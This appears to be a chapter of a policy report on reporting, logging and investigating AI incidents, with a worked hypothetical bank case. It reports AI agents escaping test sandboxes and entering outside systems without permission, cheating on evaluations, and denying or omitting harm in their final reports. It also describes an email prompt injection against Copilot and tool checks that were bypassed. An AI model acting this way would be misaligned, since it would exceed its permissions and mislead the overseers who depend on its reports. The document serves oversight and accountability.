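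Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer, the department said its systems were never compromised. The applications caused no injury or damage, and Anthropic described no deception, so the incident falls outside all four categories in the state laws. Anthropic still briefed the White House and notified each agency affected by this and similar incidents. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged these incidents less severe than earlier ones.

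Anthropic's disclosure prompted the White House's reporting demand, and Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) named the company in their headline, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A competitor that had found similar behaviour and said nothing would have avoided this attention. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

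| Incident | Who made it public | Did it meet California's threshold? | Did the company notify an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No, according to Cal OES | Yes, including the EU AI Office |
| Wiki takeover | Reuters | No, according to Mission Local | Not the EU AI Office |
| RubyGems | Independent researchers | Probably not, since nobody has established any harm | No formal report to the EU AI Office |
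| Visa forms | Anthropic | Probably not, since there was no known harm or deception | Yes, the White House and the agencies affected |

Regulators can also ask companies about events that may not have crossed a threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. But the Commission sent these questions after the incidents had made headlines worldwide, and it is much less likely to question a company whose incidents have stayed secret.

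### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues looked more systematically for events that reporting rules miss. They wrote a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied it to ten documented incidents. For each, they asked whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed facts such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

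The framework has eight criteria:

1. AI was a cause of the event, with a stated level of confidence.
2. No existing exclusion applies, such as one for military uses.
3. The event is so dangerous that it calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm. This covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer.
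4. The event shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors consider them together.
5. It caused a recognised type of harm, at one of the top two levels of severity.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries may share.

The first two criteria filter out events, and some of the others can lead to a response on their own, so an incident does not have to meet all eight criteria. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that the incident needs no international response. The test produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards.

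| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users created sexual deepfakes on a large scale | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns using AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted Kremlin-aligned disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
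| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

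The discarded cases were not trivial, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, the targeting systems fell under the military exclusion, and AI was a possible means of detecting the school shooting, not a cause of it. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The Hugging Face break-in was not among the ten incidents and injured nobody, but it would probably have called for immediate escalation as a loss of control.

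Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that can hide incidents from reporting systems. One is requiring confirmed harm even for events that are dangerous before anyone is hurt. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, but it cannot see what that person does next. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues also criticise California for requiring harm before a theft of model weights counts as an incident. The definition they quote comes from the state's whistleblower rules, and the definition for the reporting duty is even narrower.

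The second pattern is assessing every incident separately, which hides harm that builds up over many small events, as in the deepfake case. Another is a threshold that a company cannot test in practice. To apply the EU's fundamental rights criterion, a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easier to measure, but they miss moderate harm, such as a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

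The fourth pattern is treating continuous harm as a single event. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no clear beginning or end, and one conversation seldom shows whether the person would have been unwell without the chatbot. Requiring a report whenever this harm is present would create a duty that never ends, but never requiring one would leave regulators unaware of a problem affecting hundreds of thousands of people.

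Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, adapted from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first agree on categories of harm so that their figures are comparable. They would then measure these harms continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies, and set the levels at which they must report. A sudden spike, a sustained increase or a rate above a fixed limit could each trigger a report.

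For example, suppose that a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, that 0.07% of them normally show these risk factors, and that the tolerance is 0.10%. The developer would have to file a report when the number of people affected rose from about 490,000 to more than 700,000. The EU's medical device rules already require similar reporting of significant increases in non-serious incidents. However, a developer that sets its own baseline could treat a high level of harm as normal, so the fixed limit is as important as the check for increases. According to the paper, reliable baselines will require sustained data collection, probably from several developers.

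The study tests its own framework on ten incidents chosen to cover particular kinds of risk, so the share of escalations can't be generalized to all AI incidents. It also doesn't report a separate result for each incident under the EU AI Act and SB 53, so its criticism of those laws relies mainly on a reading of their texts.

Their results also depend on judgement. The deepfake and psychological harm cases escalated because assessors rated the combined harm as severe. Yet Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. Two of the five escalations might not have happened if the assessors had applied the scale strictly.

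### Near misses and internal use

The Hugging Face case is good evidence for reporting near misses. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour by its agents in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time, according to CalMatters. A report at that stage could have prompted other developers to check their own tests, although it might not have prevented the break-in, because Cal OES could not have repaired OpenAI's test environment. When Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, it found three intrusions.

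Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when there is no harm. They would also add events that are unexpected, indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or cybersecurity, or reveal a failure of safety measures. Deception could still make an event reportable but would no longer be required. These proposals cover the right kinds of events, but "unexpected" is a poor legal test because a company whose agents had escaped before could argue that the next escape was expected.

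A duty to report every near miss would produce a huge number of reports. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In the Hugging Face investigation alone, OpenAI and its outside advisers had to review billions of agent actions. If every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, a state office could receive thousands of reports about models faking the result of a programming exercise and might overlook a report about an agent that reached the internet.

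The US guidance on control incidents would only partly clarify which events cross the reporting threshold. According to Hoefer, it defines a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies could apply "reasonably foreseeable" to most cheating in tests or to almost none of it, depending on how cautious they are.

A better threshold would depend on facts engineers can establish quickly. It could require a report whenever a model gets out of its test environment, enters or changes an outsider's system without permission, or disables monitoring. The Hugging Face break-in, the wiki takeover and the visa forms would qualify, and no one would have to decide whether the model meant to deceive. The RubyGems incident would qualify only if the agents did more than retrieve public information. Cheating that stays within the test would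 not require an individual report, though companies could include it in periodic totals.

Such a threshold would have to cover internal use, where all four incidents appear to have begun. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to remain the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often using stronger versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets. The quarterly summaries that large developers send to Cal OES need not mention particular incidents. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company has a reason to do a risk assessment badly, or not at all, if the duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

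Reports on internal use would describe unreleased products and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and writing them would take engineers away from containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest confidentiality rules, periodic reports for most events, and a simple notice followed by a fuller account once the incident is over. They would reserve urgent deadlines for the few incidents that need a rapid response. This seems workable, since existing state reports need only a date, a short description and a few other details. Companies may spend more on lawyers to decide whether the deception category applies than on writing the report.

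California would also need enough staff to read the incident reports it receives. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe how the state triages incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They also say the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to adjust the categories, because some kinds of events will matter less once regulators understand them. The US road-safety agency adjusted its crash reporting in this way. It started with a broad duty in 2021 and dropped some minor crashes in 2025, when it had four years of reports to judge by. California started with a narrow duty, so it has far fewer reports to help it learn what its threshold misses.

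## How reports are made on time

An organisation can meet its legal deadline and still report an incident months after it happened, because the deadline covers only part of the delay. The full delay has four parts:

- occurrence to detection, which ends when a person or a monitoring tool first picks up a sign of the event;
- detection to recognition, which ends when staff understand that the sign points to an incident;
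- recognition to legal decision, which ends when someone with authority decides whether the law requires a report;
- decision to filing, which ends when the organisation sends the report.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal test model to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal belonging to the government agency Services Australia. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

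Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
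| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days before the email to detect the breach. It found the breach only because it was searching old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then took about another month to recognize the incident, decide to report it and file the report. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

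Australia had no 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents. If one had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have received the email 26 days earlier, but the first 54 days would have been no shorter.

There was also a delay after OpenAI sent the notice. It went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Authorities need an address that reaches someone on duty, and companies need to know it before an incident.

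OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI had judged the activity at the institute to be below its disclosure threshold because the data its agents retrieved seemed to be public. The agents had also tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls, a near miss that a website's owner would want to hear about quickly.

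Like OpenAI, Google was slow to disclose an incident. Fischer and Presta write that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a complaint about an AI system arrives on Monday. On Tuesday, engineers find records that make an incident likely. They confirm it on Thursday, and the following Monday the lawyers conclude that it is reportable. The table compares only the rules for when the reporting deadline starts to run, as if each law applied to the event.

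| Law | What starts the clock | Start in the example |
|---|---|---|
| US crash reporting order | Notice, including an unverified complaint | Monday |
| New York and Illinois AI laws | Knowing facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Tuesday |
| GDPR and EU AI Act | Becoming aware | Tuesday or Thursday |
| California's SB 53 | Discovering the incident | Probably Thursday |
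| DORA | Becoming aware for the 24-hour limit, classifying the incident as major for the four-hour limit | Tuesday or Thursday, then the moment of classification |
| US bank notification rule | Determining that a reportable incident occurred | The following Monday |

The crash order's time limit includes the time spent recognizing an incident, making the legal decision and filing the report. The US bank rule allows 36 hours for little more than filing, because the time starts only when the bank reaches a determination, even if that takes a week. A time limit that starts at "reasonable belief" falls between the two.

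"Becoming aware" is less precise. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets it for the GDPR as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation before an organization is considered aware. The word "discovery" in California's law has no such explanation.

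The start of the reporting period also depends on who in the organisation has to know about the event. Under the US medical device rules, a manufacturer is generally considered aware of a reportable event as soon as any of its employees is. The period can therefore start when a support worker learns of the event, even if that worker has never heard of the rules. This is strict, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to train such workers.

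None of these deadlines counts the time before an incident is detected, so a company that seldom checks its systems may have more time to report than one that checks them every day. US health privacy law partly addresses this by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI would have raised the question of whether a diligent developer would have noticed an agent entering a government portal before August.

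### Shortening each part of the delay

Monitoring speeds up detection only if it covers the places where incidents begin. At OpenAI, several incidents began during training and evaluation, and Gibson reports that the company has since expanded monitoring and restricted network access in both. Complaint channels can reveal incidents that monitoring misses, provided someone reads the complaints every day, including at weekends.

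Staff can detect a warning sign without recognising what it means. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that this happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Written triggers would help, because engineers wouldn't have to decide whether an event looks serious enough to record. For example, any unapproved connection from a test environment to an outside system could automatically open an incident record.

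OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, covers how cases are recognized. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, take longer.

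If OpenAI had applied the 12-day target to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, it would have had to publish by 28 August. But the breach involved a third party and would probably have gone on the slowest track. The targets are therefore weakest when an outsider most needs a warning. They also concern publication, but a company should usually warn the affected organisation well before it tells the public.

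Lawyers can decide faster whether an incident must be reported if they have already listed, for each system, which laws apply, what their thresholds are and who receives the report. A bank with four hours to notify its supervisor cannot wait for its board to meet, so it needs a named person who may file without board approval, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The board can review the decision afterwards.

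In answers to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported having a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. OpenAI reported having escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. It gave that answer before the Medicare breach, so having a plan is weak evidence that a company will report quickly.

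A rehearsal is a better test of whether a report can be made on time. Z.ai says it had held at least one live emergency drill in the previous 12 months and tested rolling back a model. A useful drill would also time each part of the delay and end with a completed mock notice. Holding it on a Sunday would show whether the authority's contact details work and whether the deputy knows she is allowed to file.

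Contracts can shorten the delay when the deployer sees the harm but only the provider can find the cause. The bank's contract should require each side to alert the other within a fixed number of hours, through a contact point that is always staffed. It should also require the provider to say which other customers have installed the same version, since that can determine whether the two-day deadline for a widespread infringement applies.

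As act legal explains, signs of a developing incident are often scattered, and staff or systems may have overwritten them by the time the provider learns of it. The bank and the provider should routinely keep model versions, inputs and outputs so that investigators can use them, and extend the retention period as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

### The bank's deadlines hour by hour

The hypothetical bank's provider installs the faulty update on the evening of Friday, 7 January 2028. At 9 a.m. on Monday, bank staff confirm that an applicant could see another person's file. They close the application portal and, at 3 p.m., classify the exposure as a major technology incident. At 4 p.m., an analyst notices that the system has rejected every applicant of one nationality since Friday. The bank tells the provider at 5 p.m.

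Each duty depends on assumptions:

- The GDPR duty falls on the bank if it is the controller of the applicants' data and the exposed files put those people at risk. Details of income and debts probably would.
- DORA applies if the exposure affected a critical service and met two of the thresholds. Here, more than 10% of the clients using the service were affected, and the loss of confidentiality harmed the business.
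- Article 73 of the AI Act applies if the scoring system is new enough, or has changed enough, to fall under the postponed high-risk rules, and if the rejections infringe EU law that protects fundamental rights.
- The bank's duty as a deployer under Article 26 depends on the same conditions, and the 24-hour limit in the draft guidance is not binding.

| Deadline | Who files, and what | What may still be unknown |
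|---|---|---|
| Monday 10 January, 7 p.m. | Bank: first DORA notification to its financial supervisor | The cause, the number of exposed files, whether anyone exploited the fault |
| Tuesday 11 January, 4 p.m. | Bank: notice of the rejections to the provider, already given, and to the market surveillance authority | Whether the update caused the rejections |
| Wednesday 12 January | Provider: Article 73 report, if the rejections are a widespread infringement | Which banks in other countries have the fault |
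| Thursday 13 January, 9 a.m. | Bank: GDPR notification to the data protection authority | Who opened or copied someone else's file |
| Thursday 13 January, 7 p.m. | Bank: intermediate DORA report, if it sent the first at 7 p.m. on Monday | The root cause and the total cost |
| Tuesday 25 January | Provider: Article 73 report, if the infringement is not widespread | Which of the rejected applicants would otherwise have received a loan |
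| Sunday 13 February | Bank: final DORA report, if it sent the intermediate one on 13 January | The root cause should be known by now |

If the bank had waited until Tuesday morning to classify the exposure, the 24-hour limit would have applied at 9 a.m. A later classification can extend that limit, but delaying the analysis to gain time would be hard to defend to a supervisor.

The table also assumes that the analyst compared rejections by nationality on Monday. Without that comparison, the bank might have fixed the exposed files and sent its DORA and GDPR notices on time, but left the discriminatory scoring in use. The AI Act reporting period would not have started. The bank can reduce this risk by checking everything a faulty update affected, including outcomes for groups of applicants.

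If the bank must also tell the applicants about the exposure, someone other than the engineer restoring the system should send the message.

### Late and incomplete crash reports

US enforcement against car makers gives some evidence of what happens when companies report badly. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although Cruise staff knew about it.

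In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November, it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California's motor vehicle department had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in the state, which probably mattered more to the company than either payment.

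In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla attributed the delay to a data collection problem, which it told the agency it had fixed. If crash data had reached Tesla's systems but not the staff who file reports, the deadline was already running during the delay.

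A regulator can spot late reports like Tesla's by comparing the crash date with the report date, but it needs video, vehicle data or witnesses to find an omission like Cruise's. For AI agents, the equivalent evidence is the technical log, which the developer usually holds.

### Making companies report promptly

Fines work best if they grow with the delay. NHTSA's maximum daily penalty would come to about $2.3 million over an 83-day delay. California's AI law instead caps the fine per violation, so a company that has already missed the deadline may pay little more if it waits another month.

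Wei and Heim warn that fines can also make companies less candid. One answer is to penalise late or false reports heavily while limiting how authorities may use prompt, honest ones. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Australia's review of the breach recommended exploring such protections. They should cover only the report itself, or a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it. The GDPR takes a moderate course by requiring authorities to consider, when they decide on a fine, whether the organisation itself notified them of the infringement.

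Whistleblower channels are most useful when an employee knows of an incident and a manager wants to delay reporting it. OpenAI lets employees who are overruled on a disclosure take the case to senior leadership, but senior leaders may be the ones who want to delay. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk or breaches of the law. Developers must update the employee monthly and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. These intervals are too long for an incident that must be reported within 15 days, so employees also need protection when they go directly to an authority.

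Reports from the public and other organisations can uncover incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added detail to another 7% from other sources. Independent researchers and journalists have already exposed several incidents involving AI agents. They can see the traces an agent leaves on an outside website, but they cannot see incidents that stay inside a company. Whistleblowers are more likely to help with those.

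### Short deadlines and the quality of reports

Companies object that short deadlines produce poor reports and take engineers away from containing the damage. Both objections have some merit, since an early account will contain mistakes, and in the first hours only a few people may understand both the system and the failure. NHTSA dropped its one-day crash deadline partly because its own follow-up often began several days later.

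But the Medicare case suggests that waiting does not guarantee accuracy. About four weeks after recording the incident, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, according to Information Age. Eighteen days later, the company said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. An early notice with the same error would at least have let the agency start its own investigation in August. A short deadline does not explain Cruise's omission either, because people inside the company already knew the missing fact.

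Much of the objection applies to full reports, not to the simple first notice that Arnold and Llerena suggest. Such a notice could include the time of the event, the system involved, the known harm, the company's response so far and a contact. It should mark each uncertain statement and give the time of the next update. Someone outside the technical team can write it from the incident record in under an hour.

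Short notices are useful only if the authority can ask for more. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to ask how long detection and containment took and how quickly the company alerted those affected. California's required report gives the date of the incident but not the date of detection. Adding the dates of detection, recognition and legal decision would take a company a few minutes and would show the regulator how long each stage took.

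## What an incident log records and how causes are found

An organisation that logged only the incidents it had to report would lose much of its evidence about a model. For example, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed before the break-in. Those signs were probably not reportable under California's law.

The log should include near misses. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the intersection. The same failure could cause a crash, and a record of it can also show whether a safeguard or only luck prevented the harm.

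Complaints belong in the log even when each one looks trivial, because a company can notice an increase in complaints only if somebody has been recording them. When users told Anthropic in August 2025 that its Claude models were giving worse answers, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. It opened an investigation only when the reports became more frequent and persistent, and then found three bugs.

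Staff should also log human overrides, such as a loan officer approving an applicant whom the scoring system refused. One override may reflect a difference of judgement, but several for similar applicants may point to an error in the model. The officer only needs to add a line giving the reason.

When an organisation decides that an event is not reportable, the log should record which law it considered, which required element was missing, what it knew at the time and who decided. *Special Considerations Causality and Severity* (2026), published by the compliance software company RadarFirst, gives similar advice. RadarFirst sells products for this purpose, but the advice is sound because a regulator may ask about the decision and new facts may change it. For example, if a developer wrote "no sign of deception" after a break-in in July and investigators found faked activity logs in August,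 the developer would know which decision to reopen.

### The fields of an entry

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists what an incident report should contain. The table compares this list with the fields an internal log needs.

| Log field | Purpose | OECD counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Times of occurrence and detection | Measure delays and show whether reports were on time | Date of first known occurrence, optional |
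| Model and version | Find other incidents with the same version | Name and version, optional |
| Configuration and data sources | Find faults outside the model, such as a changed threshold | Links to training data or model, optional |
| Use | Check whether the organisation had approved the model for this task | Task, industry and business function, optional |
| People affected | Decide whom to inform and compensate | Affected groups and amount of harm, optional |
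| Actual severity | Set priorities and check reporting thresholds | Severity and type of harm, mandatory |
| Possible severity | Keep serious near misses from looking trivial | "Hazard" or "serious hazard" on the severity scale |
| How it was noticed | Show which monitoring works | None, though the submitter's role is mandatory |
| Cause | Choose the right repair and find related events | Relation between the AI system and the incident, mandatory |
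| Action | Show what the organisation did and when | Actions taken, optional |
| Owner | Make one person responsible until the entry is closed | None |
| Closing evidence | Show that the repair worked | None |
| Links to inventory and official reports | Let reviewers find every incident for a model | Supporting material, mandatory |

The OECD started with 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the frameworks and added 19 others, but made only seven of the 29 mandatory. The mandatory criteria include a title and a description, but not the date or the name of the AI system.

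This makes sense for a form that anyone may submit, since a rejected loan applicant cannot know which version of a model the bank used. But it would be a poor minimum for a company's own log. The OECD says its framework gives no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action, which explains the missing fields for ownership and closure. A company can still adopt the framework's categories of harm and severity, so that staff do not have to reclassify an incident when they report it. The ISO/IEC draft based on this framework has grown to 36 data elements, including a category for incident analysis, and Garris says its drafters aim to keep it compatible with the OECD version.

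An incident log usually needs more than one date for each incident. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, gives separate dates for the agents' first escape, the intrusion, Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission. The editors inferred the date of the intrusion, 11 July, from Hugging Face's description of the previous weekend. A log should likewise mark which times come from records and which are estimates.

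The log should also describe severity in more than one word. Dixon and Frase suggest considering factors such as how many people the system exposed to harm, how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can remedy it. For possible severity, staff should write a sentence describing the worst outcome that could realistically have followed, because a rating alone is hard for others to check.

The log links to the model inventory, so a reviewer who opens a model's record can see all its incidents. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a similar link between incident reports and government registries of AI systems, so that investigators can trace a system's whole history.

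### The bank's entry

The hypothetical bank makes two entries for the faulty update of January 2028 because the exposed files and the rejections harmed different people and fall under different laws. By 4 February, its entry on the rejections might look like this.

| Field | Entry 2028-007 |
|---|---|
| Occurrence | Friday 7 January, 8 p.m., to Monday 10 January, 9:10 a.m., when staff closed the application portal |
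| Detection | Monday 10 January, 4 p.m., by an analyst comparing rejections by nationality; no automatic alert |
| Model and version | Provider's credit-scoring system, version 6.2, inventory number M-031 |
| Configuration and data | New table of country codes supplied with the update; approval threshold unchanged |
| Use | Automatic decisions on online loan applications, an approved use |
| People affected | 46 rejected applicants, of whom version 6.1 would have approved 29 |
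| Actual severity | Serious: unlawful refusals on grounds of nationality |
| Possible severity | About 540 applicants in a month at the same rate |
| Trigger | One country code was missing from the new table, and the system treated it as a failed identity check |
| Conditions | Updates installed without a test by the bank; no alert for rejections by group; no weekend review of refusals |
| Confidence in cause | High: provider reproduced the failure on 18 January |
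| Action | Version 6.1 restored on 11 January after notice to the authority; copy of 6.2 kept; staff reconsidered all 46 applications by 21 January |
| Owner | Head of retail credit |
| Judged reportable | AI Act: bank notified the market surveillance authority on 11 January, provider reported on 12 January |
| Judged not reportable | DORA: service stayed available and the update was authorised. GDPR: no breach of security. Exposed files reported separately |
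| Related entries | 2028-006, exposed files, same update; 2027-112, loan officer overrode a refusal after an earlier update misread another country code |
| Closing evidence | Open: corrected version must pass a test with every country code, and the new alert must work in a drill |

On 10 January, the entry would have given the cause as "unknown, update suspected". Staff should add later findings with a date and keep the original wording so that readers can see what the bank knew when it made each decision. The incident in entry 2027-112 harmed nobody, but it shows that the bank already had a reason to test country codes.

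### Rebuilding the sequence

Investigators first establish what happened, in what order, using records made at the time. For incidents involving AI agents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list three kinds of information that they need:

- activity logs, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, any outside material the model received, its written reasoning, its outputs and its actions;
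- system documentation, including the exact version, settings and history of changes, with access to the model itself in severe cases;
- details of the tools the agent used, such as a browser or a database, and of its permissions and any errors.

Without these records, investigators may know what happened but not why. In 2025, researchers disclosed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The fix depends on whether Copilot mistook the instructions hidden in the email for the user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public information does not show which happened.

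Investigators should not rely on an agent's own account of its actions. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) re-created reported incidents offline and used code to check for harm, for example by counting the rows left in a database. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A model's written reasoning is more informative, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its decision.

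### Separating the trigger from the conditions

The trigger sets off a failure, and the conditions allow it to cause harm. In the bank's incident, the trigger was a missing country code, which would have harmed nobody if the bank had tested the update first.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in can be read the same way. The company's agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time and computing power to solve it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The impossible task was arguably the trigger, and the long running time and missing safeguards were conditions. OpenAI cannot ensure that every future task is solvable, but it can limit running time and add safeguards, so changing the conditions is the more dependable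 fix.

Ezell and colleagues look for three types of factor to avoid stopping at the first plausible cause. System factors come from training and design, contextual factors come from the task, tools and information, and cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, if a web page tricks an agent into leaking data, the provider may need better filters and the deployer may need to block certain sites.

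An incident log needs room for several causes. Wang and colleagues studied 208 sessions in which an agent had caused harm. They had the same model repeat the harmful step with one thing changed, such as an added warning. At least one change sharply reduced the harm in 118 sessions, and in 62 of those, two or more changes each did so separately.

### Testing the explanation

An explanation is much stronger if investigators can reproduce the failure and then prevent it by removing only the suspected cause. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had forbidden changes. The reported cause was that the development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues recreated this setup and built a second version in which the software tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of their sessions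 with the first version and in none of 15 with the second.

The effect of the suspected cause is the difference between two rates:

effect = (share of runs with harm when the cause is present) − (share of runs with harm when it is removed)

In the Replit case, this is roughly 50% minus 0%. The bank's provider can make a similar comparison with the 46 applications. Version 6.2 rejects all of them, and version 6.1 approves 29. Version 6.2 with the missing code added also approves 29. This last run is the most informative because it changes nothing else in version 6.2. If this run had approved only 20, the update would probably contain a second fault.

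Reproducing the harm in such a test shows that a cause can produce it, but investigators still need the original records to show that it did so in the actual incident. Failure to reproduce an incident is weaker evidence. In 51 of the 108 re-creations by Wang and colleagues, five current models did not repeat the harm. The harm did occur in 39 of those 51 once the researchers used older or weaker models, allowed more steps or restored details such as how a product displays images. Most of the 12 that still failed came from reports with little information about what led up to the harmful action.

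The same method can provide evidence for closing an incident. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI ran one of its monitoring systems on records from the Hugging Face incident to see whether it would have flagged them. This test is a good minimum, but a safeguard that catches the old failure may miss a slightly different one. Across the five models that Wang and colleagues tested, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions protected by checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions. When the researchers altered the scenarios to get around those checks, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions.

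### Varying outputs and hidden changes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. *Responding to AI Incidents* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists this among the difficulties of investigations. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 20% of runs, a single rerun will go well 80% of the time, so an engineer learns very little from one successful rerun. Even 15 reruns will all go well about 3.5% of the time (0.8 to the power of 15). Recording the model's settings, including any random seed, makes reruns more comparable, although a deployer may not have access to those settings.

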